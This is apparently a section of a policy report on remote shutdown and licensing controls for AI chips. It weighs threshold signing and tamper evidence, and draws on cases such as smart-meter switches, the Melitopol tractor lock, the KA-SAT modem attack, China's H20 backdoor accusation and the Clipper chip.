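Ansari's standard for the first two is that breaking the protection should cost more than following the rules. For governments, it is enough that an attack leaves evidence others can find later by inspecting chips, cutting some open or spotting gaps in a register. This is why Ansari prefers tamper evidence modeled on nuclear inspections.

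Random inspections are more likely to catch cheating that requires many chips. If a government has secretly opened 100 of the 10,000 enclosures in a declared data centre, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the opened enclosures, provided they can recognise the damage, which can be difficult. Petrie and Aarne mention that people apparently defeated some of the seals used in the Cold War, though they doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

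Evidence of tampering does little against a government that no longer cares about being caught, just as it does little against smugglers. Ansari expects attacks on individual chips to remain too expensive to repeat thousands of times, even for a government. Petrie and Aarne are less sure, because a state that openly broke a treaty could put thousands of experts to work and develop a routine process for exploiting any weakness they found. Ansari's view seems right for attacks that edit a chip's internal circuits. But a workshop that had learned to open one weak enclosure could probably open the next much faster.

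Nuclear material is also easier to detect than smuggled chips because, as Ansari points out, it gives off radiation that helps border guards find it, and chips do not. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects countries with their consent and cannot switch off their reactors. A chip that only records tampering would preserve that arrangement, but a self-destructing chip would go well beyond what countries have accepted for nuclear power.

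### How many keyholders it takes to stop a chip

Even without a self-destruct mechanism, whoever controls the guarantee processor's updates might be able to stop chips that are being used lawfully. Dalrymple originally hoped to prevent this by building permanent limits on future rules into the chips. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this is probably infeasible in early versions, partly because it is hard to define a "kill switch" precisely enough for firmware to reject one. They accept that a global system for controlling chips would have "significant potential for abuse", and their main safeguard is to require several governments to approve any change.

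Petrie and Aarne give a simple procedure for this, in which each of *n* parties has its own signing key. The guarantee processor checks the signatures on an update, ignores duplicates and unknown signers, and installs the update only if at least *k* different parties have signed.

A thief who wants to forge an approval therefore needs *k* keys. A saboteur who wants to prevent approval has to leave fewer than *k* parties able and willing to sign. If the saboteur blocks *b* of them, *n* − *b* remain, so the attack succeeds once *b* reaches *n* − *k* + 1. With five parties:

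| Signatures required (*k*) | Keys a thief needs | Parties a saboteur must block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1, so with five parties, each extra key a thief needs means a saboteur needs one fewer party. If three of the five must sign, both attackers need three. If all five must sign, any one government can stop every chip that depends on regular approval by not signing. The only way to make both attacks harder is to add parties. If four of seven must sign, for example, both attackers need four.

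Suppose each of five parties has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign an update. If all five must sign, the update fails 41% of the time, compared with less than 1% if any three signatures are enough. These figures assume that the parties fail independently, which is optimistic. If three of the five governments are close allies, they may refuse together, and if all five store their keys in the same product, one flaw could expose every key.

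Low thresholds also increase the risk from stolen keys. In Petrie's licence schemes, a thief with the authoriser's key can mainly let chips run for longer. FlexHEG's keyholders approve the rules themselves, so a thief with enough keys could sign an update that stops the chips and changes who may approve the next update. Owners would still have to install the malicious update, but they would be used to installing updates regularly. A simple majority therefore seems the best starting point for protecting lawful chips, since it guards equally against forged rules and refused approvals.

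Some designs would in effect require unanimity. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and that the device could lock if the two disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, but either could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. With three processors and a majority vote, one bad processor could not stop the chips by itself, but the blocs would have to agree on who made the third.

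Shared control doesn't stop the enclosure from blowing the chip's fuses, which requires no one's approval. It does limit the damage from political disputes, and Petrie and Aarne discuss a further protection, in which a chip that stopped receiving approvals could fall back to a slower basic mode that nobody could revoke. A hospital's software might then keep running while governments argued. The speed would be hard to choose, because a fast basic mode would weaken the rules and a very slow one would be little better than a shutdown. If someone found a security flaw in the basic mode, nobody could fix it on a chip whose owner refused the repair.

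## Remote shutdown in meters, tractors and satellite modems

No public report describes anyone disabling an AI chip through a remote-shutdown feature, either to stop a thief or to harm a lawful owner. In a statement that Wccftech took from Reuters, Nvidia denied that it "or a remote actor" could disable one of its GPUs. Nvidia's new "kill switch", which made headlines in September 2026, has a different purpose. *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes it as a way to quarantine AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) within milliseconds when they cross a security boundary.

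Companies have remotely managed many other kinds of equipment, including electricity meters, tractors and satellite modems. These are an imperfect guide to AI chips, but managing them remotely has brought both benefits and harm.

### An off switch in every home

In *Who controls the off switch?*, Anderson and Fuloria (2010) warned about remote shutdown as energy companies were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart meters. These meters automatically report a household's electricity use and can cut off its supply on command.

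Energy companies wanted the switch mostly for customers who did not pay. European companies could not simply disconnect these customers, but could make them pay in advance. Moving a customer to prepayment used to involve court orders, home visits and sometimes threats to staff, but a smart meter can be switched over with just a message. The Italian utility ENEL had already installed more than 30 million smart meters, and Anderson and Fuloria report that it saved a lot of money this way.

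The prepayment scheme they describe closely resembles the proposals for AI chips. The company sends the meter a secret key, then uses it to authenticate either a stop command or permission to supply another 100 kilowatt-hours, which works much like a usage licence. Criminals had already attacked older prepayment systems by stealing a machine that issued credit and selling electricity at a discount. This supports Petrie's expectation that thieves with a licence key would mostly use it to keep chips running.

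Anderson and Fuloria were more worried about the command to switch meters off. A terrorist group might use it, or a hostile government might during an international crisis. A criminal, perhaps a former employee, could switch off some of a company's meters and demand a ransom to spare the rest. Anderson and Fuloria also considered that environmental activists or the British government might misuse the command. Britain planned to route all messages to meters through a central system, which the government could in principle use to cut off power to families who missed an energy-saving target. They saw no immediate threat of that, but thought the possibility would make many people uneasy.

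### Why a blackout could last for weeks

In Anderson and Fuloria's worst case, an attacker takes over the central system, switches off tens of millions of meters, and then orders them to replace their cryptographic keys. The meters then reject the energy company's messages, so it cannot switch them back on. Electricians have to bypass the meters by hand, and some householders try it themselves. Anderson and Fuloria expected some homes to go without power for weeks, and people to die of cold, electrocution or the failure of medical equipment. Replacing all the meters would take years.

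Replacing the keys is slow because millions of meters must be updated to trust the new one. If the company announces the new key in a message signed with the old one, an attacker who has stolen the old key can do the same. Another party therefore needs the power to introduce new keys, and that party's key becomes a target too. The meters can't rely on a fixed list of keys either, because new energy companies enter the market and old ones fail.

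Cheap hardware adds to the difficulty. A gas meter may have to run for 15 years on one AA battery, and its processor might take a minute to check a single public-key signature. An attacker could drain the batteries by making the meters do thousands of these checks. AI chips have plenty of power and speed, but some designs for them share the problem of fixed keys. In Petrie's security blocks, nobody can change the authoriser's key.

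### Sharing, slowing and delaying control

Anderson and Fuloria first considered putting the keys of all six big British energy companies in every meter. If hackers stole one company's key, its customers could move to another company, which would take over their meters. But a hacker with any of the six keys could also take over everyone's meters. Anderson and Fuloria therefore suggested that two companies, or one company and the regulator, should have to approve each takeover.

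The regulator's equipment could also limit takeovers to a few thousand a day. This would contain an attack but also slow the recovery. At 4,000 a day, moving four million customers away from a compromised company would take 1,000 days. The regulator would presumably need a way to lift the limit in an emergency, and an attacker would look for it.

Their other safeguards include a backup key for each meter maker, which might stay in a bank vault until the regulator persuaded a court to release it. A meter could also give 14 days' notice before moving a customer to prepayment, so that an attack using this feature would become obvious before anyone lost power. Many prepayment meters already had a local reserve of about 20 extra kilowatt-hours that a customer could release by pressing a button. Anderson and Fuloria did not want to give everyone an unlimited emergency "on" switch, because people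 could use it to steal electricity.

Some of these safeguards would work for AI chips. A notice period would give the Malaysian company time to challenge a refusal, and a local reserve resembles the slower basic mode that Petrie and Aarne discuss. Both would also help a smuggler, who would get two more weeks of computing from a 14-day notice period.

A daily limit works for stop commands but not for usage licences, because an authoriser can withhold licences by doing nothing. Limiting refusals would require a second party that could issue licences when the authoriser did not, which would give thieves another party to rob or deceive.

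### Removing the switch or defending it

The Netherlands abolished the remote shutdown switch when the large-scale rollout of smart meters began. According to Van Aubel and Poll's *Smart metering in the Netherlands*, the switch had become an important point of contention in the pilot phases because attackers might use it to disconnect hospitals and police stations. Older meters received a firmware update to disable it permanently, but some could not accept the update. Van Aubel and Poll do not know how many, and presume that replacing them would have cost too much.

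Britain kept remote disconnection and tried to secure it. ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* quotes a critic who said that a programmer at a metering company could insert code to turn off every meter on a chosen date a year later. The government invited GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, to help design layers of security to prevent simultaneous disconnection. *UK govt warned of smart meter risks in 2012* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) cites a 2016 *Financial Times* report that every meter used the same encryption key and that GCHQ had intervened. A shared key is a serious weakness because a thief who extracts it from one meter has it for all of them.

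British officials have also kept updating the rules. NCSC's *Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2019) dates the first version of its security requirements for these meters to July 2014, and the NCSC's 2021 edition revised them after a new threat analysis. The meters communicate over their own closed network, according to DCC's *Britain's secure smart meter network*, and don't use the internet.

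The Dutch decision is good evidence that an informed country may find a remote switch too dangerous to keep. But the Dutch gave up relatively little, because a grid operator can still send an engineer to disconnect a house. The example is therefore a stronger argument against remote switches for chips in declared data centres, where somebody can cut the power, than for smuggled chips.

### Twenty-seven machines from Melitopol

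In spring 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN that the thieves sent equipment more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where they found it had been locked remotely and was unusable.

Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* says the looting began with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seed drill, and eventually reached 27 machines. Farm Equipment (2022) values them at almost $5 million and says only some went to Chechnya, where GPS last located them in the village of Zakhan Yurt.

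If the report is accurate, this is a clear example of the benefit that supporters of chip controls hope for. The thieves had the machines, military transport and plenty of time, but could not start them. A video of tractors and combines on trailers supports the account of the theft, but the account of the lock comes from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman. He also said the thieves were trying to bypass the locks, and it is uncertain whether they succeeded after May 2022. They could presumably have sold the machines for parts either way.

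Reports also disagree on who locked the machines. Farm Equipment says the dealership did, while LADbible (2022) says it was John Deere. A dealer's power to lock its own stock is fairly easy to accept. If the manufacturer did it, farmers elsewhere might reasonably ask which other machines it could lock, and on whose orders. China has raised a similar question about foreign-controlled chips.

The lock was useful because the dealer knew about the theft at once and could identify the machines. Smuggled chips are often harder to identify. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported. But he could not or would not say how many chips had gone, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen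 Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

McGuire describes how Megaspeed, a suspected smuggler, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Sellers did not need an export licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company. An authoriser would probably have given it usage licences for the same reason. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. A shutdown would have been most useful then, because an authoriser that shared Nvidia's suspicions could have stopped renewing licences for all of Megaspeed's chips, including those it bought second-hand.

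### The attack on the KA-SAT network

Two months before the reports from Melitopol, hackers had used remote management to cut off legitimate users. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, they disconnected tens of thousands of customers of Viasat, an American company that sold satellite broadband in Europe through its KA-SAT satellite.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers exploited a badly configured virtual private network (VPN), a system that lets staff reach an internal network from outside. They then moved into the part of the network that Skylogic, a contractor, used to manage customers' modems, and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of modems at the same time. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' flash memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

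Viasat's account suggests that the attackers needed only a management system that could write to the modems' memory, not a shutdown feature or a forged firmware update. Viasat later also described malware on the modems. Aerospace America compared the company's report with two outside investigations and found that all three agreed that the attackers entered through the VPN.

At about 03:02 UTC, some modems in Ukraine began to flood the network with traffic, which made it hard for others to stay connected. While staff were trying to remove those modems, others began doing the same. At about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe started to drop off the network, and most of the damage was done within 45 minutes. A limit on how many modems could receive such commands per hour, like the one Anderson and Fuloria proposed for meters, might have saved most of them.

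The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, according to Viasat. The Record reports that it also made 5,800 wind turbines in Germany malfunction, although American and EU officials believed it was meant to disrupt Ukrainian government and military communications. On 10 May 2022, the UK, the US and the EU attributed the attack to Russia, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations.

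Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within several days, but customers had to wait longer. Some modems recovered through updates over the air. Others needed a factory reset, and Viasat found it quicker to send replacements. By 30 March, almost five weeks after the attack, it had shipped nearly 30,000 modems to distributors and was still supplying more.

Viasat's statements about the damage changed. Advanced Television's *Viasat* (2022) reported on 24 March that Dankberg, speaking for the company, had said many modems were permanently damaged. Six days later, Viasat wrote in a report that a factory reset could fully restore them. The report is probably more reliable because it followed a detailed examination of the modems, but the difference would have mattered little to a customer without a working modem.

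The attackers also kept attacking the network. *Defending KA-SAT* (2023), Viasat's presentation at the DEF CON security conference, describes several separate attacks that seemed designed to keep customers offline and that staff had to fight as they happened. An authoriser recovering from an attack on its licence servers should expect repeated attacks too.

### What the attack means for chips without a shutdown feature

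A data centre could be vulnerable to remote shutdown even if its chips have no kill switch, because AI servers already have management systems that hackers could misuse. A hacker who reached a server's management controller might be able to turn the server off. If the hacker could overwrite the firmware stored on a GPU's board, secure boot would make matters worse, because the chip would refuse to load the damaged copy.

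Fleet Intelligence is less dangerous in this respect because its agent only reads data. A malicious update could presumably make the agent do more, as with any program on a server. Nvidia said in November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

A licensing scheme adds the danger that one authoriser could affect many owners at once. A hacker in the Malaysian company's management network can reach that company's servers, but not those of its competitors. The KA-SAT attack was similarly confined to one consumer section of the network, and did not affect the government customers that Viasat managed directly or Viasat's other networks. Dividing chips among separate keys and licence servers would limit an attack in much the same way, provided staff did not manage them all from one system.

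### From homes and fields to data centres

AI chips differ from all this equipment in ways that make some risks smaller and others larger:

| | Electricity meters | Farm machines | Satellite modems | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Over 30 million at ENEL | 27 in the Melitopol case | Tens of thousands in the KA-SAT attack | Over 100,000 in a large training run |
| Location | Individual homes | Farms and dealerships | Homes and businesses | Mostly data centres |
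| Use without a network | Works until any prepaid credit runs out | Usually works, unless already locked | Cannot do its job | Works, unless it needs a new licence |
| Replacement | A visit to every home | Expensive, one machine at a time | Cheap, by post | Expensive, and possibly a long wait |
| An hour's outage | Dangerous for some households | Costly mainly at busy times such as harvest | Lost communications | Lost income, and danger if a vital service depends on the chip |

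AI chips are easier to repair when they are concentrated in data centres. Suppose an attack leaves 100,000 chips needing a technician, with eight chips to a server and ten minutes' work per server. A team of 40 could finish in about 52 working hours. Visiting 100,000 homes for an hour each, including travel, would take the same team more than a year. But concentration may also let an attacker reach all 100,000 chips through one management network.

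Whether a device can work offline matters most when it is stolen. A satellite modem is useless without its network, so the operator can disable a stolen one by refusing it a connection. A stolen AI chip can do valuable work without any outside connection. The Melitopol lock is therefore weaker evidence for stop commands in AI chips than it first appears, because the thieves seem to have left the machines able to receive signals, and chip smugglers would know from that case to keep their chips offline.

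AI chips are also much harder to replace than modems. Viasat could send out nearly 30,000 modems in five weeks, but few companies keep thousands of spare GPUs. This matters most if an attack damages the chips or triggers a permanent tamper response. If the chips have only run out of licences, they can restart without being replaced as soon as the authoriser is working again.

The harm from an outage depends heavily on what the chips are doing. If 100,000 chips each earn $3 an hour, stopping them costs $300,000 an hour. A 34-day outage, the time between the KA-SAT attack and Viasat's report, would cost about $245 million. A paused training run can usually resume from a saved copy, so the main loss is time. A winter blackout is worse than either because people can die within days.

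The comparison becomes less reassuring as more services come to depend on AI chips. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the uses of its GPUs. A rule that covered only data-centre chips would not affect most of that equipment, but a shutdown could still stop a hospital's cloud software. The hospital may be able to move its software to another data centre when one fails, but not if the same authoriser has stopped issuing licences to both.

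## China's dispute with Nvidia over the H20 chip

Buyers have the most to fear when the authoriser is in a rival country. In July 2025, China's internet regulator demanded that Nvidia explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways around a device's security) in the H20, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export limits. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 can be switched off remotely, but China had reason to ask because American politicians had just proposed something similar.

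### Washington's proposals and Beijing's summons

*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 5 May 2025) described a plan by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips. Foster wanted US regulators to require tracking of exported AI chips and to keep chips from starting up if they were not licensed under export controls. Foster and independent experts said that the tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. The start-up lock would be more complex, but Foster thought it was time to discuss that too.

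Foster then helped lead the Chip Security Act, which eight members of the House introduced on 15 May. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the bill as requiring location verification and does not mention a start-up lock. A similar Senate bill had appeared the week before.

The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April and let Nvidia resume them in July. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors. That month, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

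The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement. The CAC said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems and that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. It added that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

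A summons can come before a formal security review, though it is not itself a penalty under Chinese law. China announced such a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023, and Micron failed it less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying from Micron, and other Chinese companies became wary of it.

### The missing evidence

The CAC's statement did not name the American experts or describe any code, circuit or test result. Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. A company spokesperson said Nvidia's chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

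The most detailed public version of the accusation came on 10 August from Yuyuantiantan, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Yuyuantiantan's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) explains several ways to build a remote shutdown into an H20:

- A circuit in the chip's power management could cut the power or make the voltage unstable once the chip had run for a set time or reached a certain temperature. The article's example is a chip that turns itself off after 500 hours.
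- The start-up firmware could check the chip's location or authorisation, and refuse to start the chip or limit its performance.
- An update to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, could deliver an instruction that activates a hidden function.

All three are plausible, but the article gives no evidence that Nvidia has done any of them. The 500-hour timer is unlikely because ordinary use would probably have triggered it. It would run out after about three weeks of continuous use, and H20s bought before the April ban had been in China for longer than that. A timer set for several years, or a shutdown triggered by a signal, would be much harder to rule out.

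The article also overstates what Foster said. It says he called both tracking and remote shutdown mature, but Reuters attributes the confident claim to him only for tracking. The article then notes that CNAS found many of the functions needed for on-chip controls in existing chips and suggested looser export rules for low-risk Chinese customers, and it infers from this that the US decision to allow H20 sales is suspicious. But functions such as secure boot and attestation also protect customers' software, and their presence does not show that anyone has added a licence check.

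Nvidia's denial is also hard to verify. The company does not publish important parts of its software, and attestation cannot show that the firmware Nvidia approved is harmless. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked for "convincing security proofs", according to Notebookcheck's *China linked social media account escalates criticism of Nvidia H20 AI chips*. Nvidia could in principle show Chinese inspectors its source code and circuit layouts and let them take apart a sample of chips. That would be strong evidence about the H20s already sold, but it would not rule out a harmful update later, since Nvidia would still hold the key used to sign updates.

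The public evidence does not support the claim that the H20 had a backdoor, but it justifies a more modest worry that an American company could later add a shutdown mechanism to some of its chips, as members of Congress wanted. On 5 August, while Nvidia was trying to reassure its Chinese customers, White House official Michael Kratsios confirmed that the government was discussing changes to chips for better location tracking. Taipei Times quotes him as saying that the changes could be physical or in software.

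### Chinese purchases after the summons

Within two weeks of the summons, Beijing was reportedly discouraging companies from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that officials had sent notices to a range of firms, advising most strongly against using the chips for government or national security work. The advice fits a real security concern, since a hidden shutdown would do the most harm in such work, but it would also make sense as a first step towards replacing American chips.

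Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China, but the large orders never came. According to TrendForce, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H20 brought in only about $50 million in a quarter of late 2025. Nvidia's total revenue from China had averaged more than $4 billion a quarter in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Kress blamed the weak H20 sales on geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China.

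After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Washington eased its licensing policy in January 2026, but in July a US official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received limited deliveries in August, after China began granting import licences case by case. Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

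By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the refusal to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on US technology. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November, Kress said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

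These sales figures cannot be attributed solely to the rumour about a kill switch. Yuyuantiantan also complained that the H20 had only about 20% of the H100's computing power and used too much energy for the work it did. China wanted to support its own chipmakers, and it kept restricting imports when the faster H200 became available. The backdoor accusation may have given Beijing a convenient public reason for a policy it already favoured. The sales figures are therefore weak evidence of how a more neutral buyer, such as the Malaysian cloud company, would react to a real shutdown feature.

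### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia published its fullest reply, a post by David Reber, in English and Chinese on 5 August 2025. Reber was Nvidia's chief security officer, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The post was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing, because it said that the chips had no kill switches and should never have any.

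Reber begins with defence in depth, the computer security principle that a system should have several layers of protection so that no single weakness can compromise it or shut it down. He argues that a kill switch would add such a weakness, and that anyone who learned to operate it would have power over every chip that contained it. He calls it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares it with Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors that governments and companies worked together to eliminate. On this view, it would be odd for the law to require companies to fix weaknesses and also to build one in.

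Supporters of chip controls sometimes point out that people are happy to have remote wipe on their phones. Reber replies that the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature, whereas the owner of a chip with a built-in kill switch could not remove it. He compares such a chip to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

The argument is strongest against a stop command that works on every chip, because a hacker with the signing key could stop any chip within reach. Central management commands can disable thousands of devices quickly, as they did in the KA-SAT attack. The argument needs some changes before it applies to the designs researchers have proposed.

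With expiring licences, hackers would gain much less from stealing the authoriser's key, because it would mostly let them keep chips running rather than stop them. But every chip would still depend on the authoriser, which would remain a single point of failure.

Ansari contrasts Petrie's security blocks, whose strength is redundancy, with FlexHEG's single guarantee processor, which is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure on the chip. Redundancy hinders thieves but doesn't help an owner whose licences have stopped arriving. Sharing the power of approval among several governments would help that owner more.

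Reber also writes that there is no such thing as a good "secret backdoor". A published licensing scheme would answer the objection to secrecy, since buyers could read the design before they paid and outside experts could check it for flaws. However, buyers still could not remove the licence check. Similarly, in Reber's car example, describing the dealer's remote control in the manual would do little to reassure the driver.

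He is right that a control in the hardware could be a "permanent flaw". For example, the public key in Petrie's blocks is fixed, so it couldn't be replaced if somebody stole the matching private key. Firmware is easier to repair but also easier to subvert, so neither is obviously safer for a lawful owner.

The argument is weakest in its contrast with software that the user controls. Owners of Nvidia's GPUs already depend on firmware that only Nvidia can sign. The difference between optional and compulsory software has also become less clear since 2025. LexisNexis' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes an optional software update, but Nvidia has since required cloud providers outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool still cannot stop a chip from running.

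Reber's alternative is a control that owners can switch off, which protects them from its misuse. It works well for customers who want to protect their own machines, but a smuggler could switch it off too, so it does not solve the problem that led Foster to propose a start-up lock.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt phone calls strongly while letting the authorities listen with legal permission. It used key escrow, in which someone else keeps a copy of the key.

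Each Clipper chip had its own identity number and a permanent secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two halves, each useless alone, and gave them to two federal agencies. When two people made a call, their chips encrypted it with a temporary key. The chips also sent a 128-bit block of data, called the law enforcement access field, containing the encrypted temporary key. Investigators with a legal order could read the chip's identity number from this block, collect the two halves of its permanent key, and use them to recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

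The scheme needed a way to stop users from leaving out the access field or sending a false one. The receiving chip therefore checked a 16-bit checksum in the field and would not decrypt anything if the checksum was wrong. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that this check was too short. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random block passes about once in 65,536 tries. On the prototype Blaze tested, each try took about 38 thousandths of a second:

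65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

That was too slow for a phone call but practical for a stored message. The receiving chip would accept the false field and decrypt as usual, but investigators would find nothing usable in it.

Reber writes, fairly, that researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the system. But Blaze's method let users keep the strong encryption while escaping the government's control over it, and did not help outsiders listen to calls. The closest equivalent in an AI chip is a smuggler who forges a licence, not a hacker who stops a hospital's server. The flaw is therefore better evidence that compulsory controls can be evaded than that they endanger lawful users.

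The exact attack would not work on Petrie's design either, because his blocks check a full digital signature, which is far too long to guess. But the US government's most secretive and experienced codemakers missed a simple weakness that an outside researcher found within about a year. This is a good reason to publish the design of any chip control before making millions of copies.

Customers did not want Clipper, privacy campaigners and companies opposed it, and the project ended within about three years. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives on the basis of privacy and national sovereignty, and that US companies lost sales and some of their reputation.

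Like the Clipper chip, a licensing scheme for AI chips asks foreign customers to trust keys that somebody else holds, and those keys are an obvious target. Splitting each Clipper key between two agencies made it harder for one corrupt official to misuse it, but this was less reassuring to foreign buyers because both agencies belonged to the US government. Similarly, dividing a licensing key among three American departments would do little to reassure China.

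The comparison with Clipper is weaker on what the keys can do. Someone who misused Clipper's escrow keys could read private conversations, even ones recorded years earlier, without the speakers ever knowing, and the lost privacy could not be restored. A stolen licence key reveals no data, and an owner notices at once when a chip stops. If the chip has only run out of licences, it can restart as soon as a new one arrives.

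A shutdown can do harm that eavesdropping does not, such as interrupting a hospital's work by stopping its computers. Customers could also avoid the Clipper chip fairly easily, because it was officially voluntary and other encryption was available. A company that needs thousands of the fastest AI chips has far fewer alternatives, so buyers may not be able to stop a bad chip control as quickly as they stopped Clipper.

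### When the authoriser is the adversary

Most attacks on remote shutdown involve someone acting illegally, such as a thief with a stolen key, but China was worried about how the US government could use it legally. If a US agency had legal authority to refuse licences, it could stop the Malaysian company's chips without hacking anything, perhaps because of a trade dispute that did not involve the company.

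Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, connects this to weaponised interdependence, a term the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use for a state's ability to coerce others through an economic network whose central points it controls. Nvidia is such a point because it designs most of the world's AI chips. Kellerman thinks the US government could demand location data from exporters and, in wartime, could plausibly order them to disable chips abroad.

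The US has already used its position in this way. In August 2020, it restricted sales of foreign-made chips to the Chinese company Huawei if the chips were produced with American software or technology. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea risked losing access to American tools if they kept supplying Huawei, and the measure seriously disrupted Huawei's chip supply.

Huawei could keep using the chips it had because an export ban only stops future deliveries. A buyer with enough warning can stockpile chips before a ban. A licensing scheme could also cut off chips that the buyer has already paid for and installed. Stockpiling would then offer almost no protection, and the buyer would be most exposed just after spending the most money.

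Shorter licences make it quicker to stop a stolen chip, but they also increase this leverage. A government that wants to shut down smugglers' chips quickly therefore cannot easily avoid gaining the same power over its allies' chips.

### The F-35 comparison

A similar argument has troubled buyers of the F-35, an American fighter jet that many US allies fly. Rumours spread in 2025 that the US could disable the jets with a secret kill switch. According to Kellerman, no such switch exists, but the jets need regular maintenance, software updates and American intelligence for mapping and targeting. Farrell and Newman quote a former US defence official who called this a "kill chain" that the United States essentially controls. Washington could withhold this support, which would gradually make the jets less useful.

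CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from F-35 purchases or reconsidered them. Concern about American control through software was one reason, but so were rising costs and a wish for more independence. The F-35 case is about as ambiguous as the H20 case, because in both, buyers became suspicious without public proof of a kill switch and had other reasons to look elsewhere.

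An AI chip's maker currently has less power over its customers than a fighter jet's maker does. If Nvidia stopped supporting the Malaysian company's GPUs tomorrow, they could keep doing useful work for years on their existing software, though they would miss security fixes and might not work with new programs. A usage licence would make the chip more dependent on its supplier than the F-35 is, because the chip would stop working as soon as the licence expired, whereas a jet can keep flying for some time after its supply of spare parts is cut off.

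### Lost customers and wider exports

CSIS argues that controls in American chips could drive customers away. Companies in Europe or Israel might win business by presenting their chips as neutral, even if those chips were technically no better. Beijing could cite the controls as a reason to support domestic chipmakers such as Biren and Moore Threads. CSIS also expects Beijing to portray even limited tracking as American overreach.

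How many customers would leave depends partly on how likely they think a shutdown is. Suppose a chip is useful for five years, and at the start of each year there is a fixed chance that the authoriser will cut it off for good:

| Chance of a cut-off each year | Share of the five years' use that the buyer can expect |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 20% | 54% |

A buyer who puts the risk at 0.5% loses very little and would probably stay with Nvidia if its chips were even slightly better value. At 5%, a rival chip that did 14% less work for the same price would be equally attractive, and at 20%, so would one that did little more than half as much. These figures treat each chip separately and leave out the harm from losing all of a country's chips on the same day, so a government might reasonably reject a risk that a single company would accept.

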